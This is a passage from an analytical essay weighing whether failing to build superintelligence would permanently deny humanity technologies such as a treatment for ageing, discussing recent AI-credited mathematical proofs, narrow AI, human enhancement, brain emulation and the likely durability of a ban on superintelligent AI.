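The motion of a planet around a star is reducible, if nothing else disturbs it. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate the planet's position a thousand years from now without working through the years in between. Wolfram often contrasts this with Rule 30, a rule for colouring rows of squares in which each square's colour depends on three squares in the row above. Starting from a single black square, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Wolfram suspects that nobody can find the colour of the billionth square in that column without doing roughly a billion steps. He hasn't proved this, and in 2019 he offered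 a prize to anyone who could settle the question.

If a process is irreducible, greater insight won't help a quality superintelligence predict its outcome. Faster hardware still helps, but people can use it too. If the effects of an ageing drug over thirty years were irreducible, even brilliant researchers would have to either simulate the body in enough detail or give people the drug and wait thirty years.

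Engineers can often avoid the problem, because they don't need to predict everything. Nobody can say exactly how the air will swirl behind a lorry, but manufacturers still build lorries that work. Wolfram himself accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and one could describe much of science as a search for these pockets. A superintelligence might find some that people would never notice. This is the most promising case for premise 3, because here people lack insight rather than time or equipment.

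### Could superintelligence be less useful than people expect?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that we have little reason to expect superintelligence to solve our biggest problems. It responds to people who would accept serious risks to get superintelligence sooner. Some favour building energy-intensive data centres even if this makes climate change worse, because they hope a superintelligence will then fix the climate.

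The chapter presents a dilemma. A mind with every possible intellectual ability might be able to solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited mind is easier to imagine. To be useful soon, it would have to ignore irrelevant information and concentrate on human problems, but its designers might accidentally remove abilities that the solutions require.

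The chapter also points out that problems such as poverty and climate change are hard partly because solving them requires huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution for even a superintelligence to find.

This is a good reason not to rely on superintelligence to protect the climate, but most of it barely affects premise 3. The chapter is about the foreseeable future, whereas the stunting argument would still work if superintelligence took ten thousand years to become useful. The point about cooperation applies to goals like ending poverty, which requires billions of people to cooperate, but discovering how to reverse ageing might require only a laboratory and some volunteers. The risk of building in the wrong limits is more relevant, though designers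 could try again over a long enough period.

### Better minds, better experiments

Amodei answers this sort of scepticism by describing a "virtual biologist", an AI that chooses experiments, directs robots or human assistants and invents new ways to measure things. He says people wrongly imagine AI as a tool for analysing data that somebody else has collected. A virtual biologist could reduce the shortage of data.

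Suppose that finding a treatment for ageing takes twenty experiments in sequence, each lasting thirty years because researchers have to see how long people live. The work would take 600 years. A blood test that showed within a year whether a treatment was slowing ageing would cut that to twenty years. Amodei guesses that a reliable measure of this kind may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing.

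He thinks that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of them are tools for measuring or changing living things. He thinks these discoveries depend heavily on talent. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small projects that nobody expected much from, and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general.

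Amodei estimates that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Amodei's reply is convincing against the view that extra intelligence would add very little, but it is much weaker evidence for premise 3, because people did eventually see what CRISPR could do. He calls his forecast the "compressed 21st century", meaning that the progress human biologists would have made anyway would come sooner. Even his suggestion that people might live to 150 extrapolates from the gains of the 20th century. His reply would support premise 3 only if people could never develop some of the necessary tools, such as the blood test for ageing.

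### The Navier–Stokes equations

By late 2026, AI companies were claiming discoveries that people had sought for decades. If any of these had been beyond human ability, it would be strong evidence for premises 2 and 3 together. Assessing each claim means asking whether people were already close to the discovery and whether they can check and understand it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they do, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one official version of the problem allows. A group of roughly 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased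 model, found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.

People had already done much of the work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had made this work for a fluid without friction, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes making the force smooth as the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that the two mathematicians were the heroes of the story.

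OpenAI also had a hint, since it began the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort, and that mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. If they do, it will also be harder to tell how close people were to a discovery before an AI made it.

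OpenAI used another model to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the one mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the code with OpenAI's written paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

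Understanding has come more slowly. Mathematicians began trying to follow the argument when OpenAI released it, and at a meeting in London at the end of October, many complained about AI papers that people can barely read.

The discovery is also a theorem. According to Quanta Magazine, it has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed.

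### Other discoveries credited to AI

In October, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe subatomic particles, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had proved that its mathematics is sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists declared in November that the AI had succeeded. The committee had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but its members said that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

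The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof was delayed because too few mathematicians like Balaban worked on it, not because it was beyond human ability.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case to judge. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) describes how Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the result, and that his summary of Claude's part might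 make no sense.

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct. The article that gives his estimate also says nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code proves the real hypothesis, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof.

This is better evidence for premise 3 than the Yang–Mills result, because mathematicians had failed to settle the hypothesis for 167 years, and the AI contributed steps that its human partner couldn't immediately follow. But Alpöge had steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He had also only had the proof for a short time, so his confusion is weak evidence of what mathematicians could understand after ten years of study.

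In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work, which suggests that people could understand enough of it to use it. It also presents ten newer results. OpenAI said at first that there had been no progress on the main results for these problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A company's own account of how far people were from solving a problem is therefore not very reliable.

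Outside mathematics, Amodei gives the example of AlphaFold, a narrow AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He credits it with doing much better than decades of careful physics modelling by people. Biologists can check its predictions in a laboratory. But they could already find many proteins' shapes by experiment, though often slowly, so AlphaFold's success is mainly evidence that AI can speed up discovery.

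### How much human work would it have taken?

It is hard to tell whether successes like these show anything beyond speed, as a rough calculation illustrates. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, the agents' work would equal about 44,000 researcher-years.

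That is an enormous amount of work for one theorem, but the imaginary civilisation's ten million researchers could do it in less than two days, and they have a million years. Even if the theorem took a thousand times more work than calculated, its discovery would only be delayed.

The calculation assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth no more than an hour of a good mathematician's, apart from the difference in speed. A quality superintelligence would make this assumption false, because it could have ideas in an hour that people wouldn't have in any number of hours. But the success doesn't show that the agents had such ideas. Thousands of agents with ordinary ability, working very quickly on a problem that people had nearly solved, would be enough to explain it.

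### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An AI may have ideas that no person has had but that people could learn. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They treated these patterns as concepts and kept only those that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it showed up in AlphaZero's games but was hard to account for using patterns from human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in fresh positions.

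Four leading grandmasters then worked on chess puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Four players is a very small group, and they may have improved partly because they got used to an odd kind of puzzle. But the experiment suggests that people may be able to learn ideas that a much stronger machine uses and they don't yet know. Experts had studied chess for centuries, apparently without using these ideas, yet the players learned something of them from a few examples.

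But the experiment couldn't have found a concept that people are unable to learn, because the researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to a weaker program. It also provides little evidence about whether people would have found the ideas by themselves, since following an idea is usually much easier than having it.

### A result that speed couldn't explain

To get better evidence for premise 3, researchers could slow an AI down to human speed and give it and a large team of human experts the same important technical problem, one with little existing work to build on. Both would have the same data, laboratory and number of working hours. If the AI solved problem after problem of this kind while the human teams made no progress, its advantage would have to come from the quality of its thinking rather than its speed.

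The Yang–Mills problem has a second part, the mass gap, which the AI's proof doesn't address. Witten thinks there is nothing like Balaban's work to build on for this part, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". An AI that solved it soon would be more impressive than one that finished Balaban's programme. But this would still be evidence about mathematics, and a working treatment for ageing would be much closer to what premise 3 claims.

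The researchers could also give the human teams the finished treatment and ask them to work out how they might have found it. If the teams found a route using only ideas and tools they already had, people could probably have discovered the treatment themselves. If they failed, that would be evidence for premise 3, but not conclusive evidence, because even a large team working for twenty years would do only a tiny fraction of the research that people could do in a million years.

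## Are there other ways to reach them?

Premise 4 claims that nothing short of superintelligence would develop the technologies people can't develop by themselves. This might be false even if human teams could never find a treatment for ageing on their own, because they could have help from something less than superintelligence.

Superintelligence should be compared with the best alternative, and the main error people make about this premise is to compare it with today's science instead. Suppose that a superintelligence would reverse ageing by 2060 and that scientists working as they do now never would. Scientists with the best tools, training and organisation that people could develop without superintelligence might do it by 2300. In that case, doing without superintelligence would delay the treatment by 240 years, whereas the comparison with today's science implies that the treatment would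 never arrive.

The idea-production model gives a rough estimate of how much an alternative would have to help. Unaided researchers would take 4.2 million years to reach fifty times today's level of technology. An alternative that made every researcher a little over four times as productive would get them there within the civilisation's million years, and one that made them ten times as productive would cut the time to about 417,000 years.

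### Narrow AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies well before they get close to building superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would prevent such systems by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which doesn't combine all three properties at that level. Examples include a program that can only design drugs and a general system that answers questions but never acts by itself.

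In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says "we may lose surprisingly little" of the benefits of AI by stopping there. Many of the best systems for scientific prediction are already narrow, and millions of human scientists can use them. He says we don't need an AI nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because we already have nuclear physicists.

Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer this way, and he calls the delay a real drawback. He also considers the possibility that tools could never deliver some enormous benefit. He answers that people can wait and build more powerful AI once they can guarantee that it is safe. This responds to the fear of losing the benefit forever, but it leaves open whether premise 4 is true.

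*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives a reason to think that narrow AI would be enough. John Sotos, a physician, uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains, including biotechnology, so he concludes that extremely capable savant software for biotechnology must exist before any superintelligence does.

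Sotos worries about people using such software to design plagues, but the same reasoning would apply to cures. If a superintelligence could reverse ageing through its skill at biology, a program with only that skill might do it first.

The definition doesn't quite prove this. It implies that software must be superb at biology by the time a superintelligence exists, but one general system might become superb at biology and everything else at once, without anyone having built a separate biology program. A savant could also be far better at biology than human biologists and still much worse than a superintelligence. And some discoveries may depend on combining many fields.

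A more practical limit is that somebody has to decide what a narrow tool should do. AlphaFold and the program that solved the Pythagorean triples problem both worked on questions people had already stated exactly. If reversing ageing requires a concept nobody has, nobody will know which tool to build. Aguirre suggests combining many components, none of them close to general intelligence, into systems that are general and highly capable as a whole. That could help, but such a system might itself become capable enough to count as a superintelligence.

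### Large groups of AI systems

Aguirre would also allow general AI systems that are no better than people. A single one would add little to a large research community, but its owners could copy it.

Suppose the imaginary civilisation with ten million researchers also ran a billion AI systems, each doing the work of ten people. It would then have about a thousand times as much research effort. In the idea-production model, its technology would reach about 310 times today's level after a million years, instead of 31. If the systems duplicated a lot of one another's work, so that λ was 0.5 instead of 1, technology would still reach about 98 times today's level.

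Adding more systems helps much less with the combination search, because a thousand times as many tests would cover only about 50 possible changes instead of 40. If no individual system could think of the key idea, a billion copies might not either, although systems with different training and experience might do better than identical ones.

A group this large might also be a collective superintelligence, which Bostrom defines by what the group can do, not by the ability of its members. Aguirre says one power of superintelligent systems is the ability to form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. His proposed caps on the computing power used to run AI might well rule out a billion systems working together.

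### Better-organised science

Human groups can improve too. *SRG 4*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that organisations become more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways of pooling what their members know. Its examples of past improvements include writing, printing, money and new forms of business organisation.

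If researchers lost half their working time to paperwork and to repeating experiments that others had done but never published, removing all of that waste would only double their output, which is less than the fourfold improvement that the civilisation in the model needs. But if narrow AI also tripled what researchers achieved in each hour, their output would rise sixfold. Testing each substitute by itself therefore makes premise 4 look safer than it is.

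Better organisation can save time, and a prize or a shared database might also lead people to ideas they would otherwise have missed. One commenter on the post doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they are. Another replied that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better "weak AI". A third pointed out that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI.

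Bostrom expects less from connecting brains directly to computers. Implants carry serious health risks, and our eyes and ears already take in information very well. A faster connection wouldn't help much if the brain couldn't process the information any faster.

### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Another possibility is to produce cleverer researchers. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos. It can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and add up thousands of small genetic effects on intelligence to give each embryo a score. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

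The expected gain depends on how much the scores differ between siblings. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If a score predicts a share *p* of the variation in IQ across the population, about half of that variation appears between siblings. The best of ten embryos will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average of the ten, so:

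gain in IQ points = 1.54 × 15 × √(p/2)

| Share of variation the score predicts | Standard deviation between siblings | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 33 per cent | 6.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 14 per cent | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 4.9 per cent | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

The most optimistic row matches the estimate by Shulman and Bostrom (2014) in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points between siblings, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reports their results. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that common genetic differences can explain 33 per cent of the variation, and uses that figure.

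The lower figures come from a geneticist's critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. It uses 14 per cent, from a large study of siblings, as the most that any score of this kind could predict. The scores then available predicted only 4.9 per cent. The critique also points out that a gain of six points is smaller than the average eight-point difference between two IQ tests taken by the same person a month apart.

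Real clinics would do worse, because patients often have only about five embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. In the cost-benefit analysis, the gain after these losses was only 0.39 points in one group of real patients and 0.68 in another, using the scores available in 2016. *How to Make Superbabies*, an article by a supporter of the technology, credits the screening company Heliospect with gains of about three to seven points. If the critic's 14 per cent limit is correct, parents would need about 16 embryos to gain seven points.

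Small average gains could still produce many more exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve and everyone gained six points, about five times as many people would score above 160. But this would require nearly all parents to use IVF, and according to the cost-benefit analysis, even 10 per cent of Americans probably wouldn't. IQ scores also become less meaningful at such high levels, and a high score doesn't guarantee important discoveries.

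Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought larger gains could build up over several generations, and that iterated embryo selection could produce them much sooner. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take only about six months, because nobody would have to grow up between rounds.

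Twelve rounds of six points each would add 72 points in about six years, but the gains would probably shrink as selection used up the useful genetic differences, and a score based on ordinary people might stop working for embryos so unlike them. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the technique might be a route to superintelligence, but that making eggs and sperm from stem cells is the main technical obstacle. The children would also be less closely related to their parents, which many parents might not accept.

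The critic's objections are strong reasons to doubt that embryo selection will transform science soon, but they support premise 4 less strongly. The six-point limit applies to a single choice among ten embryos, and a civilisation that lasts a million years could work on iterated selection or direct genetic editing for tens of thousands of years.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing mind by running a model of a scanned brain on a computer. An emulated scientist would be no cleverer than the original, but people could run it faster or make thousands of copies.

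The technology is a long way off. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. If the largest brain that scientists could map doubled in size only once a decade, they would be able to map a human brain in about 190 years.

A wiring diagram also isn't enough to build a working model. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but for decades afterwards they couldn't simulate all of the worm's behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strongly they affect one another or how they change with experience.

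These problems could delay emulation for centuries, but they don't obviously prevent it forever. Researchers can practise on small brains, compare each model with the living animal and then move on to larger brains. Bostrom thought emulation and biological enhancement were both likely to succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technologies.

### Enhancing people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI now, think enhancing human intelligence is the most promising next step. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification, reports that Yudkowsky sees it as a main way to avoid extinction from AI, if people can first delay AI for long enough.

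Their plan, set out in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on their book's website, starts with shutting down the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Biologists would then make researchers one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Many of these researchers would spend years or decades working out how to make a superintelligence share human goals before anyone built one.

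Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives and to become better at noticing their own mistakes. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they recommend investing in other approaches as well.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* says it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and it does not propose enhanced people as a permanent substitute for superintelligence. But it rejects the idea that humanity must either build superintelligence now or never have its benefits.

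### Do the substitutes count as superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists Bostrom's five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, enhanced biological brains, links between brains and computers, and networks or organisations. The last four don't require anyone to design an artificial mind.

This creates a dilemma for people who use the stunting argument to support building superintelligent AI. Suppose a community of genetically enhanced scientists develops a treatment that reverses ageing. If the community counts as a superintelligence, premise 4 may be true, but people have obtained the treatment without superintelligent AI. If it doesn't, premise 4 is false in this case, because something short of superintelligence has developed the treatment.

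Emulated scientists create the same dilemma. A large group of AI systems is slightly different, because if it counts as a superintelligence, it is also a superintelligent AI. The argument would then support building such a group, but not any single system more intelligent than people.

It isn't always clear what counts as superintelligence. A commenter on *SRG 4* points out that even someone three standard deviations of IQ above von Neumann couldn't be an expert in every field at once. One such person probably wouldn't meet the definition, but a university full of them might.

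The stunting argument can survive the dilemma if at least one valuable technology is beyond all the lesser substitutes. Suppose that unaided people would never reach 100 valuable technologies, and that enhanced people and better tools would provide 90 of them without counting as superintelligence. Premise 4 would still be true of the other ten, and a civilisation without superintelligence would be permanently limited, but it would lose only ten technologies instead of 100. Nobody knows the real numbers, and we can't estimate them if we ignore the substitutes.

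Supporters of the stunting argument can reply that the substitutes would take too long. Enhanced children have to grow up before they can do research, and emulation may be centuries away. Such a delay would matter a great deal to people alive today, but it doesn't show that the discoveries would never happen.

A better reply is that a civilisation might ban the substitutes for the same reasons it banned superintelligent AI. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the basic danger of superintelligence is how much power it would give to whoever controls it, or to the system itself. He warns that intelligence augmentation might help against a rogue AI but could also create new risks of misuse. Aguirre lists human bioengineering, eugenics and nuclear technologies as areas where societies have already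 set limits.

But the same fears might lead a civilisation to ban powerful technologies directly. If people refused molecular manufacturing because it could produce terrible weapons, they would go without it even if they knew how to build it. The loss would come from their decision rather than from a lack of intelligence. Better-run research and many narrow AI tools would also probably survive a ban on enhancing people.

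The substitutes could also gradually become superintelligence. A discussion under *SRG 4* replaces the machine in Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person", who designs better people, who design better people in turn. One commenter objects that even an ultraintelligent wasp might be unable to build a simple computer, so the process wouldn't necessarily continue. But the post itself suggests that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

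If so, a civilisation that used the substitutes would eventually arrive at superintelligence anyway. The substitutes would not be lasting alternatives to superintelligence, but the civilisation wouldn't be permanently limited. To remain stunted, it would have to refuse to build superintelligent AI directly and also prevent this gradual change or fail to achieve it.

### The test cases with the best alternatives

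Premise 4 looks weakest for **self-replicating interstellar probes**. The main doubt was whether a probe could handle unexpected problems when help was many light years away. An emulated engineer or an AI of about human ability might be able to do this without exceeding the best people in every field. Engineers could test the whole system on asteroids and nearby moons first. A superintelligence might design a faster or more reliable probe, but there is no clear reason why only a superintelligence could design one that works.

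For **molecular manufacturing**, narrow AI seems well suited to much of the work. Designers would need to find arrangements of atoms that hold together and move in the right way, a problem they can state fairly exactly and partly test by simulation. Sotos assumes that if dangerous self-replicating nanotechnology ever appears, people could make it without a superintelligence. But people with narrow AI might be unable to make a machine with thousands of parts that all had to be right at once. Premise 4 would then require that a superintelligence could find a method that they couldn't.

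**Reversing ageing** is again the hardest case. Yudkowsky and Soares think biomedical research could continue without superintelligence, using gene therapy, other new treatments and narrow AI. They also suggest preserving people's brains after death until medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a person this way. Even if it worked, preservation would only help people wait for a treatment that somebody would still have to discover.

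Enhanced or emulated scientists might help more. If the key idea required 200 years of study, someone who learned five times as fast could finish in 40 years. An emulated scientist running at ten times human speed could finish in 20 years without ageing.

If the only way to find a treatment for ageing were to try every combination of 100 changes, a superintelligence would fail too. Premise 4 is therefore true for ageing only if a better method exists and no mixture of enhanced people, emulations and tools short of superintelligence would ever find it.

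## Would the failure be permanent?

Even if only a superintelligence could find such a method, people would lack it forever only if they never built one. Premise 5 claims that a failure to build superintelligence will be permanent.

A pause ends on a set date or when some agreed event happens. An indefinite ban has no end date, but people can still repeal it, as they can most laws. Failing to build superintelligence would limit civilisation permanently only if nobody ever reversed that failure, whatever duration the original law set.

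Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a similar distinction between pauses and bans in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. The difference matters most when people can't agree, because a pause would then lapse while a moratorium would stay in place.

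Even a treaty "of unlimited duration" need not be meant to last forever. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper on timing that Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a treaty, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### What could make it last for good

Bostrom's example of a lasting plateau is a stable world regime that blocks new technology. In November 2023 he told Florence Read of the website UnHerd how AI could help such a regime stay in power. Governments can already intercept phone calls and social-media posts, but they need analysts to review them. AI could estimate what every citizen thinks of the government and combine this with facial recognition and credit card records. A powerful enough regime might then make itself impossible to overthrow.

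None of this surveillance requires superintelligence, so a regime could use narrow AI to stop anyone from building anything better. But even if nobody could overthrow the regime, it could still lift the ban. Its rulers would grow old and die, and over thousands of years some of them would probably want superintelligence to treat ageing or give them more power. For the ban to last, each generation of rulers would have to agree with the one before or be unable to change the policy.

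A collapse of civilisation could also end progress, but only if people never recovered. Bostrom told Read that many collapses might not be existential catastrophes, because another civilisation could arise hundreds or thousands of years later. Suppose that each civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence before it collapses, and that people recover from 90 per cent of collapses. The chance that somebody eventually builds superintelligence is about 91 per cent. If people recovered from only half of collapses, the chance would be about 67 per cent.

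However, collapse is an awkward example for the stunting argument. People who never recovered would also lack antibiotics and computers, so most of their loss would not come from lacking superintelligence.

People might stop wanting superintelligence. Ord gives the example of eugenics, which intellectuals discussed widely between about 1880 and 1920. He thinks those intellectuals would be bewildered to learn that people later gained the ability to alter future generations and chose not to use it, without inspectors in every laboratory. He says that nobody is doing it, which is a slight overstatement, since companies such as Heliospect already help parents choose embryos. The example shows that a moral norm can hold back a technology, but also that educated opinion can reverse within a century. A similar reversal could later turn people in favour of superintelligence.

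Bostrom also describes how superintelligence could be postponed indefinitely without anyone opposing it. People often want to put off something unpleasant when it is about to happen, even if they were happy to agree to it in advance. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date for a superintelligence arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer, then do the same on each new date.

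Superintelligence could be postponed forever even if everyone involved were perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades may suit each group, and by then others with their own reasons for delay will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it if a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

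Finally, people could lose the ability to build superintelligence. If the number of researchers shrank forever, they might never do enough work to succeed, but a decline of that kind ends in extinction unless something stops it.

### How long would a ban last?

A simple calculation shows how reliable a ban would have to be. If it has the same chance *p* of breaking down every year, the chance that it survives *n* years is:

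(1 − p)ⁿ

If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it is more likely than not to have ended after 69 years. Its chance of lasting a century is about 37 per cent.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Years until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
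| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 37 per cent | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 6,931 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 0.00007 per cent | About 1 million | 99.9 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

A ban would have an even chance of lasting a million years if its chance of breaking down each year were about one in 1.4 million. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so no written law has lasted even a hundredth of a million years.

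A ban is less likely to last if several governments each have to keep it. If ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of abandoning the ban every year, there would be a 9.6 per cent chance each year that at least one did so. The ban would then have an even chance of lasting about seven years.

But a ban can fail without anybody building a superintelligence. A country might start a project and then give up, or others might restore the ban before the project finished. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, and only one breakdown in ten led to a superintelligence, the yearly chance of somebody building one would be 0.1 per cent. Civilisation would then have an even chance of going 693 years without one.

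A ban could also prevent superintelligence forever without lasting a million years, if humanity went extinct before the ban ended. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of going extinct each year, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. Bostrom had something like this in mind when he told Read that our civilisation was unlikely to remain on track through a thousand-year wait. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, extinction would have about a 1 in 11 chance of coming first. Humanity would then never build superintelligence, but it would have lost its future to extinction rather than to a plateau.

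### If the yearly chance changes

The calculation assumes that a ban is as likely to fail in its thousandth year as in its first. Ord suggests that a moratorium could become easier to keep, because people would get used to it and investors would stop funding the technology. Enforcement might also improve as inspectors learned where to look.

Suppose a ban's chance of breaking down is 1 per cent a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The ban then has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting forever. Most of the risk comes early, so a ban that survives the first few centuries will probably never end.

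But the chance of failure has to fall quickly enough for the ban to have any chance of lasting forever. If it were 1 per cent in the first century, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the ban would be certain to fail eventually. It would have only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of lasting a million years.

A ban could also become harder to keep. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, until people could run a superintelligence on consumer machines and nobody could govern it. Ord worries that developers might crowd just below the legal limit, ready to race as soon as it lifts. If the yearly risk of breakdown began at 0.1 per cent and doubled every century, the ban would have an even chance of lasting about 300 years, less than half as long as if the risk had stayed constant.

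Another complication is that nobody knows the yearly chance of breakdown. Someone might think a ban has a 95 per cent chance of being the ordinary kind, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of breakdown, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to a regime that practically never fails. They should then give it about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a million years. If they first averaged the two yearly chances, to get 0.95 per cent, they would wrongly conclude that its chance of lasting that long was almost zero.

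The chance of a permanent ban depends almost entirely on how likely the extreme cases are. Most past laws are poor evidence about that, because no government has yet controlled the whole world or had AI to watch everyone in it.

### What a long delay costs

If a ban eventually ends, civilisation has lost time but not its whole future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much is lost through delay if the aim is to create as many worthwhile lives as possible. Our local supercluster, a large group of galaxies, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

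Bostrom concluded that people with this aim should care about safety far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while realistic delays last for years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of its value. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains about as much in expectation.

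A thousand-year ban would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so by Bostrom's arithmetic it would be worth imposing if it raised the chance of a successful future by more than one in a million. But if a stunted future is worth almost nothing by comparison, a 1 per cent chance that the ban became permanent would lose as much expected value as a ten-million-year delay. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic should therefore care little about how long a ban lasts, provided that it ends.

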